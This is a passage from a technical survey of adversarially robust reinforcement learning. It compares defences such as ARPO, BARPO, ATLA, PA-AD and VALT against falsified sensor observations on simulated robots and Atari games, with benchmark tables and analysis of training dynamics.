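The example proves that a trap can exist even when the ordinary and robust optima coincide, but it cannot show how common such traps are in larger problems.

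### The same pattern in simulated robots

Li and colleagues then built ARPO on PPO. According to their pseudocode, the agent collects experience without an adversary. For each recorded state, ARPO uses gradient search to seek the observation that most reduces PPO's objective, by making actions that turned out well less likely or those that turned out badly more likely. The update improves the objective at that observation. Falsified observations therefore never affect the collected data, which rules out the replay-buffer problems of naive adversarial training. However, this adversary is computed one step at a time, so it only approximates the strongest adversary of the theory.

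| Task | Ordinary PPO, natural | ARPO, natural | Ordinary PPO, lowest under attack | ARPO, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

The worst-case return is the lowest score across six attacks, two of which are adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. According to the paper's figures, natural return fell by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, while worst-case return rose on all four.

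On Hopper, the critic-based attack raised the ARPO agent's score from 2,101 to 3,156. An attack cannot raise the score of an optimal policy, so training had clearly stopped well short of one.

The result on Humanoid was worse still. ARPO's natural return was 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary PPO. ARPO also did worse under attack, even though it was trained for the worst case. Its lowest score over four attacks was 522, compared with 910 for PPO.

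These scores are consistent with a trap but do not prove there is one. An agent that merely learned too slowly for the length of training could have scored the same, and the paper's pictures of hills and valleys are illustrations rather than measurements of the robots' objectives.

### BARPO: an adversary that changes behaviour

The proposed remedy is bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO). "Bilevel" means that the agent and adversary have different objectives, whereas in ARPO the agent maximises the same return that the adversary minimises. BARPO's adversary looks for the observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. The agent still tries to maximise its return at that observation.

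SA-PPO searches for the same altered observation as BARPO but uses it differently. Suppose an action has probability 0.50 at the true observation and 0.45 at the altered one. SA-PPO's penalty pulls the second probability towards 0.50 whether the action was good or bad. BARPO's loss raises that probability if the action turned out better than expected and lowers it if worse.

In the two-state problem, a different adversary can remove the trap. An adversary that changes the agent's behaviour as much as possible always swaps the two observations, so the agent faces the ordinary problem with the labels exchanged. An agent that always rests can then improve by climbing when it sees Low, because it is really in High. From there it learns to climb on both observations. If training stopped halfway, with the agent climbing only when it sees Low, the agent would have the worst policy for when nobody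 attacks.

Li and colleagues justify the new adversary by proving that when an attack lowers the return through small gradient steps, the damage is at least proportional to the KL divergence it causes. BARPO relies on the converse, that observations chosen for a large KL divergence do a lot of damage, which doesn't follow from the theorem. The MAD attack also searches for observations that cause a large KL divergence, and it barely hurt their ordinary Walker2d agent.

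The full method also includes what they call guidance, which is the ordinary PPO loss on true observations. The total loss is

ordinary PPO loss + κ · adversarial loss,

so a larger κ puts more weight on robustness.

### Separating the adversary from the guidance

Since BARPO makes two changes, Li and colleagues also tested each alone. Each cell gives the natural return followed by the lowest return under the six attacks.

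| Task | ARPO with guidance | BARPO without guidance | Full BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,997 / 1,086 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Guidance alone restored most or all of the natural return that ARPO had lost. It barely changed the worst-case return on HalfCheetah (1,079 to 1,086) and lowered it on Ant (1,648 to 1,185). Changing only the adversary raised natural return by 75% to 156%. It also roughly tripled the worst-case return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and raised it by 61% on Ant, but barely changed it on Hopper.

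On HalfCheetah and Ant, the robustness therefore came from the new adversary, while guidance mainly improved natural performance. Adding guidance to the new adversary reduced worst-case return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of ARPO with guidance to persistent low-return traps. Its natural returns don't fit this explanation well, since they are higher than full BARPO's on three of the four tasks. The remaining problem is fragility, which is the usual problem with ordinary training.

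BARPO still trades natural return for worst-case return. On Ant, raising κ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered natural return from 5,596 to 5,024 and raised worst-case return from 439 to 2,825. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered natural return from 5,133 to 3,843 and raised worst-case return from 749 to 3,436. If training were reaching an optimum shared by both objectives, putting more weight on robustness would not reduce natural return this much.

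### Comparison with the other PPO defences

Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method, using the official code for the three older defences. They picked each method's median agent using natural return and four attacks that need less compute, and tested only that agent against the two learned adversaries. The table again gives natural return and the lowest return over all six attacks.

| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | BARPO |
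|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO has the highest worst-case return on every task, by a wide margin on Walker2d and a negligible one on Hopper. On Ant, SA-PPO has the higher natural return and does better under five of the six attacks. BARPO's worst-case return is higher there only because one learned adversary cut SA-PPO's return to 2,355. On Humanoid, where the paper reports no results for learned adversaries, the lowest scores were close, at 6,031 for BARPO and 5,889 for SA-PPO.

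The paper calls BARPO's lead statistically significant because its average often exceeds a rival's average plus one standard deviation. Those standard deviations come from 50 episodes played by one chosen agent. They don't measure how much the result would vary if the agents were retrained, which a comparison of training methods needs.

Later tests ranked the older defences differently. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained each defence with and without SA-PPO's penalty and attacked every agent with 2,328 learned adversaries. These were the lowest returns:

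| Task | SA penalty alone | RADIAL alone | RADIAL + SA | WocaR alone | WocaR + SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,028 | 4,614 | −89 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 859 | 1,054 | 596 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 543 | 3,977 | 185 | 4,444 |

WocaR was the weakest method without the penalty but among the strongest with it. RADIAL also gained on every task. The absolute scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because Andam and colleagues reported the most robust agent from a search over settings rather than a median one.

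They also derived bounds on the loss under attack that contain the SA penalty and either RADIAL's or WocaR's loss, which gives a theoretical reason for combining them. Their algorithm sets the weight on robustness automatically, raising it whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen fraction of the natural return. With the SA penalty, this raised the lowest return on Walker2d from 401 to 3,866, while natural return fell by 6%. On Hopper, it slightly lowered the worst-case return and cut natural return from 3,555 to 2,276, so an automatic weight does not remove the trade-off either.

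*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, by the same three researchers, reports that SA-PPO's original code implements its noisy gradient search incorrectly and that later codebases inherited the error. The error may have affected the older defences in Li and colleagues' comparison, but nobody has measured by how much. Neither paper tested BARPO.

### How much depends on a shared optimum

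Li and colleagues' claim that ARPO gives up return unnecessarily depends on the ISA-MDP, in which no permitted perturbation changes the best action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) defends this restriction by proving that if the optimal Q-function is continuous almost everywhere, then almost every state with a single best action has some perturbation budget small enough to leave that action best. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* makes the stronger claim that the difference between the ISA-MDP and the SA-MDP is negligible in complex environments.

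The theorem does not show that the budgets used in experiments are small enough. Its argument also works only for a finite number of actions, such as joystick moves. There may be no small enough budget for the simulated robots, whose best torques shift with almost any change in the observation.

BARPO without guidance also relies on the assumption. In the two-state problem, always swapping the observations did no lasting harm because climbing was best in both states. If the best actions had differed, the agent would have learned to respond to each observation with the other state's best action, and would have failed whenever nobody attacked.

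Part of the argument holds whether or not a shared optimum exists. On all four main tasks, full BARPO beat ARPO on both natural and worst-case return, and on Humanoid even ordinary PPO had a higher lowest score under attack than ARPO. So, as far as these attacks can measure, ARPO failed to maximise its own objective. But BARPO's worst-case returns are also far below its natural ones, at 1,340 against 3,684 on Hopper. BARPO may get stuck as well, or it may be that no policy can do much better at these budgets.

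The evidence comes from five simulated robots, all trained with PPO and small networks. The tests did not include Atari games, where the assumption of a shared optimum is most plausible.

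## Training against an adversary that also learns

ARPO and BARPO compute their attacks one step at a time, so neither searches for observations that cause harm at later steps. An adversary that learns from whole episodes can find them. Training then involves two learners, and each one's task changes whenever the other improves.

### Learning to attack a frozen agent

The contraction proof for the SA-MDP showed that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the agent's rewards negated. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this result to build an attack, which later papers call SA-RL.

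The attack treats the frozen agent as part of the environment. The adversary receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the box to give ŝ. The agent acts on ŝ, so the chance that the next state is s′ is

Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a),

where p is the environment's own transition probability. This depends only on s and the adversary's choice of ŝ, so PPO can train the adversary as it would any other agent. The attacker has to run the victim but doesn't need its gradients.

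SA-RL did more damage than the robust Sarsa attack to ordinary PPO agents on all four robots tested. On Ant, the agent scored 268 under robust Sarsa and −872 under SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 489 and −660. The negative scores mean that the robots moved backwards. SA-RL's search took a lot of computation, with 100 to 200 adversaries trained against each agent.

In the paper's smallest example, an agent with no neural network crosses a grid towards a target by following a table of optimal actions. An adversary can shift the agent's observed position by one square and, once trained, repeatedly makes the agent walk into traps. As with the route home past the bomb, a smoother network would not remove this weakness.

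### ATLA: taking turns

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) uses this attack during training:

1. Start with an untrained agent and an untrained adversary, each with its own policy and value networks.
2. Freeze the adversary. Let the agent act on falsified observations, and update it with PPO.
3. Freeze the agent. Collect fresh episodes, and update the adversary with PPO on the negated rewards.
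4. Return to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues gave each side one update per turn and did not tune this ratio.

They also gave the agent memory. When the agent is frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process. The agent's problem is harder when the adversary is frozen, because several true states can now produce the same observation. This makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best action generally depends on what came before. For example, if a car's GPS reading suddenly jumps sideways, the car's earlier positions show that the reading is probably false. In the grid example, a standard solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. The robot agents used an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step.

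The table gives each agent's natural return, followed by its lowest return under six kinds of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Task | SA-PPO, no memory | ATLA, no memory | PPO with memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,060 / 784 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
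| Walker2d | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone gave little protection, but it helped agents that trained against an adversary. According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's figures show that ATLA had lower robust returns on both. Combining ATLA, memory and SA-PPO's penalty gave the best results. No agent was trained with memory and the penalty but without a learned adversary, so the table can't show how much the adversary contributed to those results.

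Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably but needed more steps than ordinary PPO. Progress was uneven. One Hopper agent's natural return was 3,440 a fifth of the way through training, 1,161 at two fifths and 3,013 at three fifths.

### PA-AD: choosing a direction instead of an observation

SA-RL's adversary must output one number for every component of the observation, which means 111 numbers for Ant and thousands for an Atari frame. The agent's action is much smaller, with eight numbers in Ant and at most 18 options in Atari. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack that exploits this difference by splitting the adversary in two. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning how the agent's behaviour should change, and an "actor" uses gradients to find an observation in the box that causes the change.

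For an agent with action probabilities, the director picks a direction, such as "more left, less right", and the actor pushes the probabilities as far that way as the budget allows. The adversary loses nothing by pushing this far, because its objective at each step, Σ π(a | ŝ) · Q_W(s, a), is linear in the action probabilities. If a small shift in some direction does harm, a larger one does more. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director yields a worst-case adversary, provided that the actor solves its own problem exactly. For agents that always take their preferred action, the director picks a target action instead.

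PA-AD's smaller search helps most when the observations are images. In Pong, with a perturbation budget of about a twentieth of a grey level, an ordinary DQN agent scored 20 against SA-RL but −21 against PA-AD, with both attacks trained for the same number of steps. On simulated robots, PA-AD was the stronger attack on three of four tasks. It needs access to the agent's network, which a defender has during training.

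Replacing SA-RL with PA-AD in the alternating scheme gives PA-ATLA. Sun and colleagues compared it with the strongest version of ATLA:

| Task | ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

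On every task, each agent outperformed the other against the kind of adversary it had trained with. The differences were small under SA-RL but large under PA-AD. ATLA's robustness on Ant was therefore largely specific to one way of searching for attacks, even though both adversaries had the same goal and budget.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* later reported less favourable results for PA-ATLA, whose lowest score across all attacks beat ATLA's only on Ant (2,700 against 2,408). PPO with the SA penalty and no learned adversary scored 3,196 on Ant, with half as many training steps. ATLA did better than PPO with the penalty alone on the other three tasks.

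### Why two learners can chase each other

In a made-up example, a robot must turn towards a target that is equally often on its left and its right. It earns 1 for turning the right way and 0 otherwise, and an adversary can swap left and right in its observations. If the robot follows its observations, the adversary learns to swap them. The robot then learns to do the opposite of what it observes, so the adversary stops swapping, and the robot goes back to following its observations. Each change is a correct response to the other learner's current behavior, but the robot never becomes more robust.

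The cycle persists even with smaller updates. If x is the probability that the robot trusts its sensor and y is the probability of a swap, the average reward is x + y − 2xy. The point x = y = ½ is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If both sides take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 4η². With η = 0.1, the pair takes about 32 steps to circle the equilibrium and nearly doubles its distance from it each time, until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

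Penalising extreme behaviour can stop this. If each side is penalised by λ/2 times the squared distance of its own probability from ½, the factor becomes (1 − ηλ)² + 4η². With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 this is about 0.94, so the pair spirals inwards. The penalty works here because it pulls both probabilities towards ½, where the equilibrium already is, but in most problems it would also move the equilibrium.

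*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that softened alternating updates converge in an idealised game, though its adversary changes the traffic, not the observations. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) studies a game between a critic and a simulator that is being learned. A KL penalty gives this game a single equilibrium, and a separate proof shows that the average of each player's successive versions converges. The policies themselves can still oscillate, as in the robot example, where they keep circling while their averages stay close to ½.

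The relative speed of the two learners also affects training. According to Schott and colleagues, training can become highly unstable if the adversary changes too fast, while an agent that trains too long against one fixed adversary overfits to it and forgets how to handle earlier ones. They report that the adversary usually gets more updates than the agent. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, warns that an adversary rewarded with the exact negative of the agent's reward may stop improving, so that the agent overfits to a weak opponent.

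Adversarial opponents illustrate the problem of training against an adversary that learns, although they pose a different threat from corrupted observations. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this adversary controls the other player in a game, so it influences what the agent sees by moving, without touching the sensors. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues trained such players for simulated two-player sports, and they beat agents that played well against ordinary opponents. Agents that could not see the opponent's position resisted them much better but played worse against ordinary opponents. Strength in these games is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that beats the latest opponent has not necessarily improved overall.

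### Forgetting in a simulated wind farm

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, observed similar behaviour with falsified observations. Their agent angles two simulated turbines so that the wake of the front one interferes less with the one behind. The adversary falsifies the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. They compared three ways of training the pair with PPO:

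- In the "arms race", each new agent trains only against the latest adversary, and each new adversary only against the latest agent.
- In "synthetic self-play", each new agent trains against all earlier adversaries, chosen at random for each episode.
- In "self-play", both learn at the same time.

The arms-race agent's performance on true readings fell to its lowest point in the fourth round and later recovered. An agent trained against all earlier adversaries performed better on true readings in nearly every round, but it too forgot how to handle them after the eighth round. The adversaries also forgot, and later ones from both methods did less harm to a fixed, model-based controller than the first ones. Only self-play seemed to settle, with the adversary dominating the agent. Quick and colleagues think it likely that none of the three methods would ever converge.

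One arms-race agent was nevertheless very robust. It produced 7.9% more power than turbines that just face the wind, even under the worst attack in the final comparison, while an agent trained on random sensor errors produced 39% less. But Quick and colleagues picked this agent from the whole sequence because it did best against the adversaries, and they warn that other training runs would almost certainly give different results. When learners cycle, the last agent may not be the best, so choosing which agent to keep is part of the method.

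### What stability theory proves

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), analysed a case simple enough for exact results. In a linear-quadratic system, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the agent's control u and the adversary's disturbance w, and the costs are quadratic. In one of their examples the state x is a single number:

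x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx.

Together these give x′ = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) · x. The state shrinks towards zero if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if outside that range. With K = −4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the agent looks safe. If the adversary trains against the frozen agent, it keeps raising L, and the system becomes unstable once L passes about 2.5. This agent has no finite worst-case cost, so the adversary's training has no solution.

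Training can still fail from a better starting point. An agent with K = −6.6 can withstand the worst disturbance, and the adversary settles at L = −2.56. If the agent then trains for long enough against this frozen adversary, it learns to exploit that particular opponent and makes the system unstable itself. The cost at each step is (1 + K² − 2.07L²) · x², where the last term penalizes the adversary's effort. At L = −2.56 that term is about −13.6, so when K is close enough to zero, the cost is negative and the agent can lower it further by letting x grow.

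The remedy is to train the adversary to convergence after every small update of the agent. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that if the initial agent can withstand the worst disturbance, it can still do so after every update, and training reaches the Nash equilibrium. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies convergence for actor-critic methods, again in the linear-quadratic case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* adds that, in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and an adversary that is too strong can reduce robustness.

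These adversaries push on the system itself. If one instead adds an error δ to the observed state in the example above, the agent applies u = −K(x + δ), and with K = −4.6 the next state is

x′ = 0.63x − 2.07δ.

If δ never exceeds ε, x eventually stays within about 5.6ε of zero. An observation attack with a fixed budget therefore cannot cause the runaway growth of the original example, though a much smaller deviation may make a walking robot fall over. The 2.07 also depends on K, so the agent's policy determines how much a false observation matters. The theorem does not account for this dependence, for memory, or for an SA-MDP in which no policy is best from every state.

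The convergence proof therefore does not apply to observation attacks. Training too long against one frozen opponent is still a danger with these attacks, as the left-or-right robot shows. Starting from an agent that already withstands some attacks is sensible by analogy, but the theory doesn't prove that it works for falsified observations.

### One critic for both sides

Alternating training needs separate episodes for the agent and the adversary. It also works poorly with algorithms that reuse old experience, because the adversary has to learn from episodes played by the current agent, and that agent keeps changing. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid both problems with virtual alternative training (VALT), which builds on the actor-critic method SAC.

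VALT uses the fact that the two sides' values are mirror images. If Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return after action a with the adversary active from the next step on, the adversary's value for showing ŝ in state s is

−Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · Q(s, a).

The agent's critic therefore already provides the value estimates the adversary needs. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the agent's and adversary's Bellman equations have the same solution with opposite signs. The adversary can then improve using stored experience and the agent's critic, without running episodes of its own. Training it still takes computation, and the critic's errors carry over to it.

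VALT also softens the adversary. Instead of always showing the worst observation, the adversary pays a penalty for departing from uniform random noise within the box. With a KL penalty of weight α, it shows each ŝ in the box with probability proportional to

exp( −V(s, ŝ) / α ),

where V(s, ŝ) is what the agent can expect if it acts on ŝ in state s. (SAC's bonus for varied actions is included in V.) Suppose that there are only two possible observations, with values of 10 and 6. At α = 4, the adversary shows the worse one 73% of the time. At α = 1,000 it shows each about half the time, and as α approaches zero it always shows the worse one.

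VALT-SOFT trains a network to approximate this distribution. VALT-EPS mixes random noise with the result of a two-step gradient search, and gives the search more weight as training proceeds. The table compares their lowest scores across all attacks with those of two other SAC-based defences, one using only the SA penalty and the other alternating between training the agent and training an adversary with PPO.

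| Task | SA penalty only | Alternating | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,026 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,180 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 68 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

VALT needed between 0.5 and 3 million steps, depending on the task, and alternating training needed between 5.5 and 13 million. Despite the extra steps, alternating training did worse than both versions of VALT on every task except Hopper, where all the scores were close. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training makes it hard to balance the two learners, and that the softened problem has an equilibrium that is easier to reach. On Walker2d, however, the penalty alone did best.

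The policy must also be trained against the adversary that the critic assumes. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary from the policy update on Ant but kept it in the value estimates, VALT-EPS scored 3 even without an attack. They attribute this to the critic learning about attacks that the policy never learned to counter, which made its estimates increasingly pessimistic. As the attack grew stronger, their attempt to combine WocaR with SAC collapsed in a similar way.

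The adversary's strength during data collection may also matter. In the Ant runs under constant attack, VALT-SOFT's adversary was at full strength (α = 4) from the start, and three of eight runs failed, compared with the usual two. Nakanishi and colleagues then kept the adversary present at every step but gradually lowered α from 1,000 to 4, so that the attacks were almost pure noise at first. All eight runs learned stably. The median agent's natural return was 6,420, compared with 6,069 at constant strength, and its lowest score under attack was 3,022, compared with 2,908.

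All these counts and scores come from Ant. On HalfCheetah, where the adversary falsified every observation at constant strength, the paper describes training as less prone to collapse but doesn't report how many runs failed. Eight runs is also a very small sample. If a quarter of runs failed regardless of the schedule, all eight would succeed about one time in ten, and three or more would fail about one time in three.

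## When to switch the adversary on

A trainer can switch the adversary on at the first training step, after a warm-up on clean observations within the same run, or once ordinary training has finished. Switching it on means perturbing the agent's observations while it acts in naive adversarial training, or adding the regulariser's penalty to the loss if the method uses a robust regulariser.

### What the agent stands to lose

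If the adversary is on from the first step, the agent may never learn the task. It has no skill to lose yet, because its network's weights are random, but its data come from near-random behaviour with few rewards, and falsified observations make those rewards rarer still. The PPO agents that learned almost nothing under constant attack illustrate this risk, although their adversary was misdirected.

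After a warm-up, the agent can do part of its task, so its data contain some successes, and it still explores a lot. If the adversary is switched on at this point, the agent can lose this partial skill, or a penalty like SA-DQN's can make its mistakes harder to correct.

A fully trained agent earns plenty of reward and estimates the value of its actions well, but it may stop producing good data as soon as the trainer falsifies its observations at full strength. A Pong agent that loses every point under attack produces experience little better than a beginner's. It can also forget how to play when its observations are accurate. Fully trained agents usually explore very little. In the Atari experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues, exploration declined until the DQN agents took one random action in 20, or one in 100 on RoadRunner, so they would rarely try a different strategy.

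### The first retrained agents

The earliest experiments all attacked agents that were already trained. Kos and Song trained their Pong agent with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that runs several copies of the game in parallel and has no replay buffer. Once the agent had achieved the best possible score for several episodes, they let it continue learning with every frame perturbed. When it played well again, they froze and tested it. They retrained some agents with FGSM at budgets of 0.001 or 0.005, and others with random noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1.

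Strong enough random noise also made the agent more resistant to FGSM, although this noise was 10 to 100 times larger than the FGSM perturbations. The agent recovered with every frame under attack, whereas Behzadan and Munir's DQN agents did not. The two experiments used different algorithms, frame sizes and budgets, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Kos and Song also took a single frame, shifted it in the FGSM direction and in a random direction, and mapped which action the network chose. The original agent's map was a patchwork of small regions with different actions. Retraining seemed to fragment it further, even after they merged actions that have the same effect in the game. This suggests that retraining had not made the agent generally less sensitive to small changes. Kos and Song warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still fool the retrained agent.

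Pattanaik and colleagues retrained agents that had already finished training on CartPole, Mountain Car, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They used DDPG for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values, for CartPole and Mountain Car. Retraining lasted as long as the original training, from 40,000 steps on Mountain Car to 2 million on HalfCheetah. They report comparing agents with equal numbers of training steps; otherwise, the retrained agents would have had twice as much training. They don't make clear whether the ordinary agents had a second period of clean training.

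The retrained agents did better over a wide range of physical conditions, such as heavier carts and longer poles. But Pattanaik and colleagues did not test them under observation attacks, so the results show only that training on falsified observations can help an agent cope with changed physics.

### Warm-ups and rising budgets

Regularised methods made the clean start part of the recipe. Most of them also raise the perturbation budget ε gradually from zero.

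| Method | Tasks | Steps before the penalty | Steps with the penalty | How ε rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Atari | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | Over 4 million steps |
| SA-DDPG | Simulated robots | 1 million | 1 million | Over 0.5 million steps |
| SA-PPO | Hopper, Walker2d | None | 2 million | Over 1.5 million steps |
| RADIAL-DQN | Atari | 6 million | 4.5 million | Over 4 million steps |
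| RADIAL-A3C | Atari | 20 million | 10 million | Over 6.7 million steps |
| RADIAL-PPO | ProcGen | 2.5 million | 22.5 million | Exponentially, then linearly |
| RADIAL-PPO | Simulated robots | 1 million | 3.1 million | Exponentially, then linearly |

(ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels.) The share of training done without an adversary ranges from zero to two thirds. SA-PPO has no separate warm-up, but gradually raising its perturbation budget, ε, has a similar effect. On Hopper, ε grows by about 0.0001 per update, so a tenth of the way through training it is only 0.01, compared with a final value of 0.075. An agent can therefore train with an adversary from the first step and still learn its basic skills almost undisturbed.

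For RADIAL on Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues started from the ordinary DQN agents released with SA-DQN, so that any difference would come from the robust training. They found that fine-tuning a finished agent generally made training more effective and helped agents reach high natural returns, but they gave no figures for robust training that didn't start from a finished agent. According to the published schedules, their DQN agents trained for 10.5 million steps in total and SA-DQN's for 6 million, so some of RADIAL's lead on Atari may come from longer training.

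The closest thing to a direct comparison of timings for observation attacks is an experiment on ProcGen. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL agents in a single run of 25 million steps, with the penalty starting after 2.5 million. They also tried adding the penalty to agents that had already finished training, and found similar results, but gave no scores for that version. They reported the single run because it needed less computation overall. They describe it as training "from scratch", but it includes the clean warm-up. This suggests that a short warm-up can be enough for this method. The comparison doesn't include attacks from the first step, and the agent didn't act on falsified frames in either version.

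### When fine-tuning wears down a good agent

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, every robust DQN agent starts from the same clean agent, which was trained for 6 million steps, and then trains for another 4.5 million. The perturbation budget rises to 1/255 over the first 4 million of these additional steps. Using the same starting agent is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show how much the clean pretraining contributes.

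The agents in the final tables also may not all have had the same warm-up. The follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, repeats the protocol but says that the SA-DQN and RADIAL agents were the officially released ones, and its scores for them at 1/255 are identical to those in the earlier paper. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN with a gradient search scored 33,380 without an attack and 20,482 under attack, close to the 34,032 and 20,402 in the original SA-DQN results. If these were the same agents, their warm-up lasted 1.5 million steps, not 6 million.

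The 2024 paper's training curves, from five runs per method, show that late fine-tuning can make a good agent worse even if it never acts on a falsified frame. On BankHeist, the natural returns of SA-DQN and WocaR tended to fall as fine-tuning continued, as did their returns under attack. RADIAL's natural return fell on RoadRunner. The paper attributes the decline to robustness terms that conflict with the ordinary loss and teach the agent worse actions.

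Its alternative, CAR-DQN, keeps the ordinary learning target but requires the network to match it at the worst observation in the box. For each recorded transition the error is

max over ŝ in B(s) of | r + γ · max over a′ of Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |.

The loss gives most weight to the transitions with the largest errors. Suppose the target for an action is 10, and the network outputs 10 at the true observation but 7 at the worst-case one. The error is 3, and training raises the 7. If later experience shows that the action is worth only 4, the target falls to 4 and training lowers both estimates. SA-DQN's penalty would instead keep favoring the action until the ordinary loss had brought its estimate below another action's.

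On RoadRunner, the ordinary agent scored 41,492 without an attack and 0 under PGD. CAR-DQN with a gradient search scored 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 under PGD, so it gained robustness without losing skill. Part of its higher score without an attack may come from the additional 4.5 million steps. In a separate test, agents that minimised an average error, much as ordinary DQN does, scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under PGD.

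CAR-DQN can overfit too. Its target comes from the true state, because the agent never experiences what would follow if the falsified observation were real. The paper calls the gap between the two possible targets L_diff. It shows that the error CAR-DQN would ideally minimise lies between |L_train − L_diff| and L_train + L_diff, where L_train is the error it minimises in training. Once L_train falls below L_diff, reducing it further no longer guarantees progress, because the lower limit rises. With L_diff at 2, for example, lowering L_train from 2 to 0.5 reduces the upper limit from 4 to 2.5 but raises the lower limit from 0 to 1.5.

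### Fine-tuning against faulty motors

The most detailed comparison of a pretrained start with training from scratch perturbs actions, not observations. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, simulated faulty motors on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The agent sees its true state, but the torque at each joint differs from what it commanded by a factor that stays the same throughout an episode:

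executed torque = (1 + δ) · commanded torque.

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, δ ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, and on Ant from −0.5 to 0.5. If δ is −0.3, a command of 1.0 produces 0.7. An agent can learn to compensate for a weak motor by pushing harder, but it has no comparable way to compensate for a false observation, which may hide the information it needs to choose an action.

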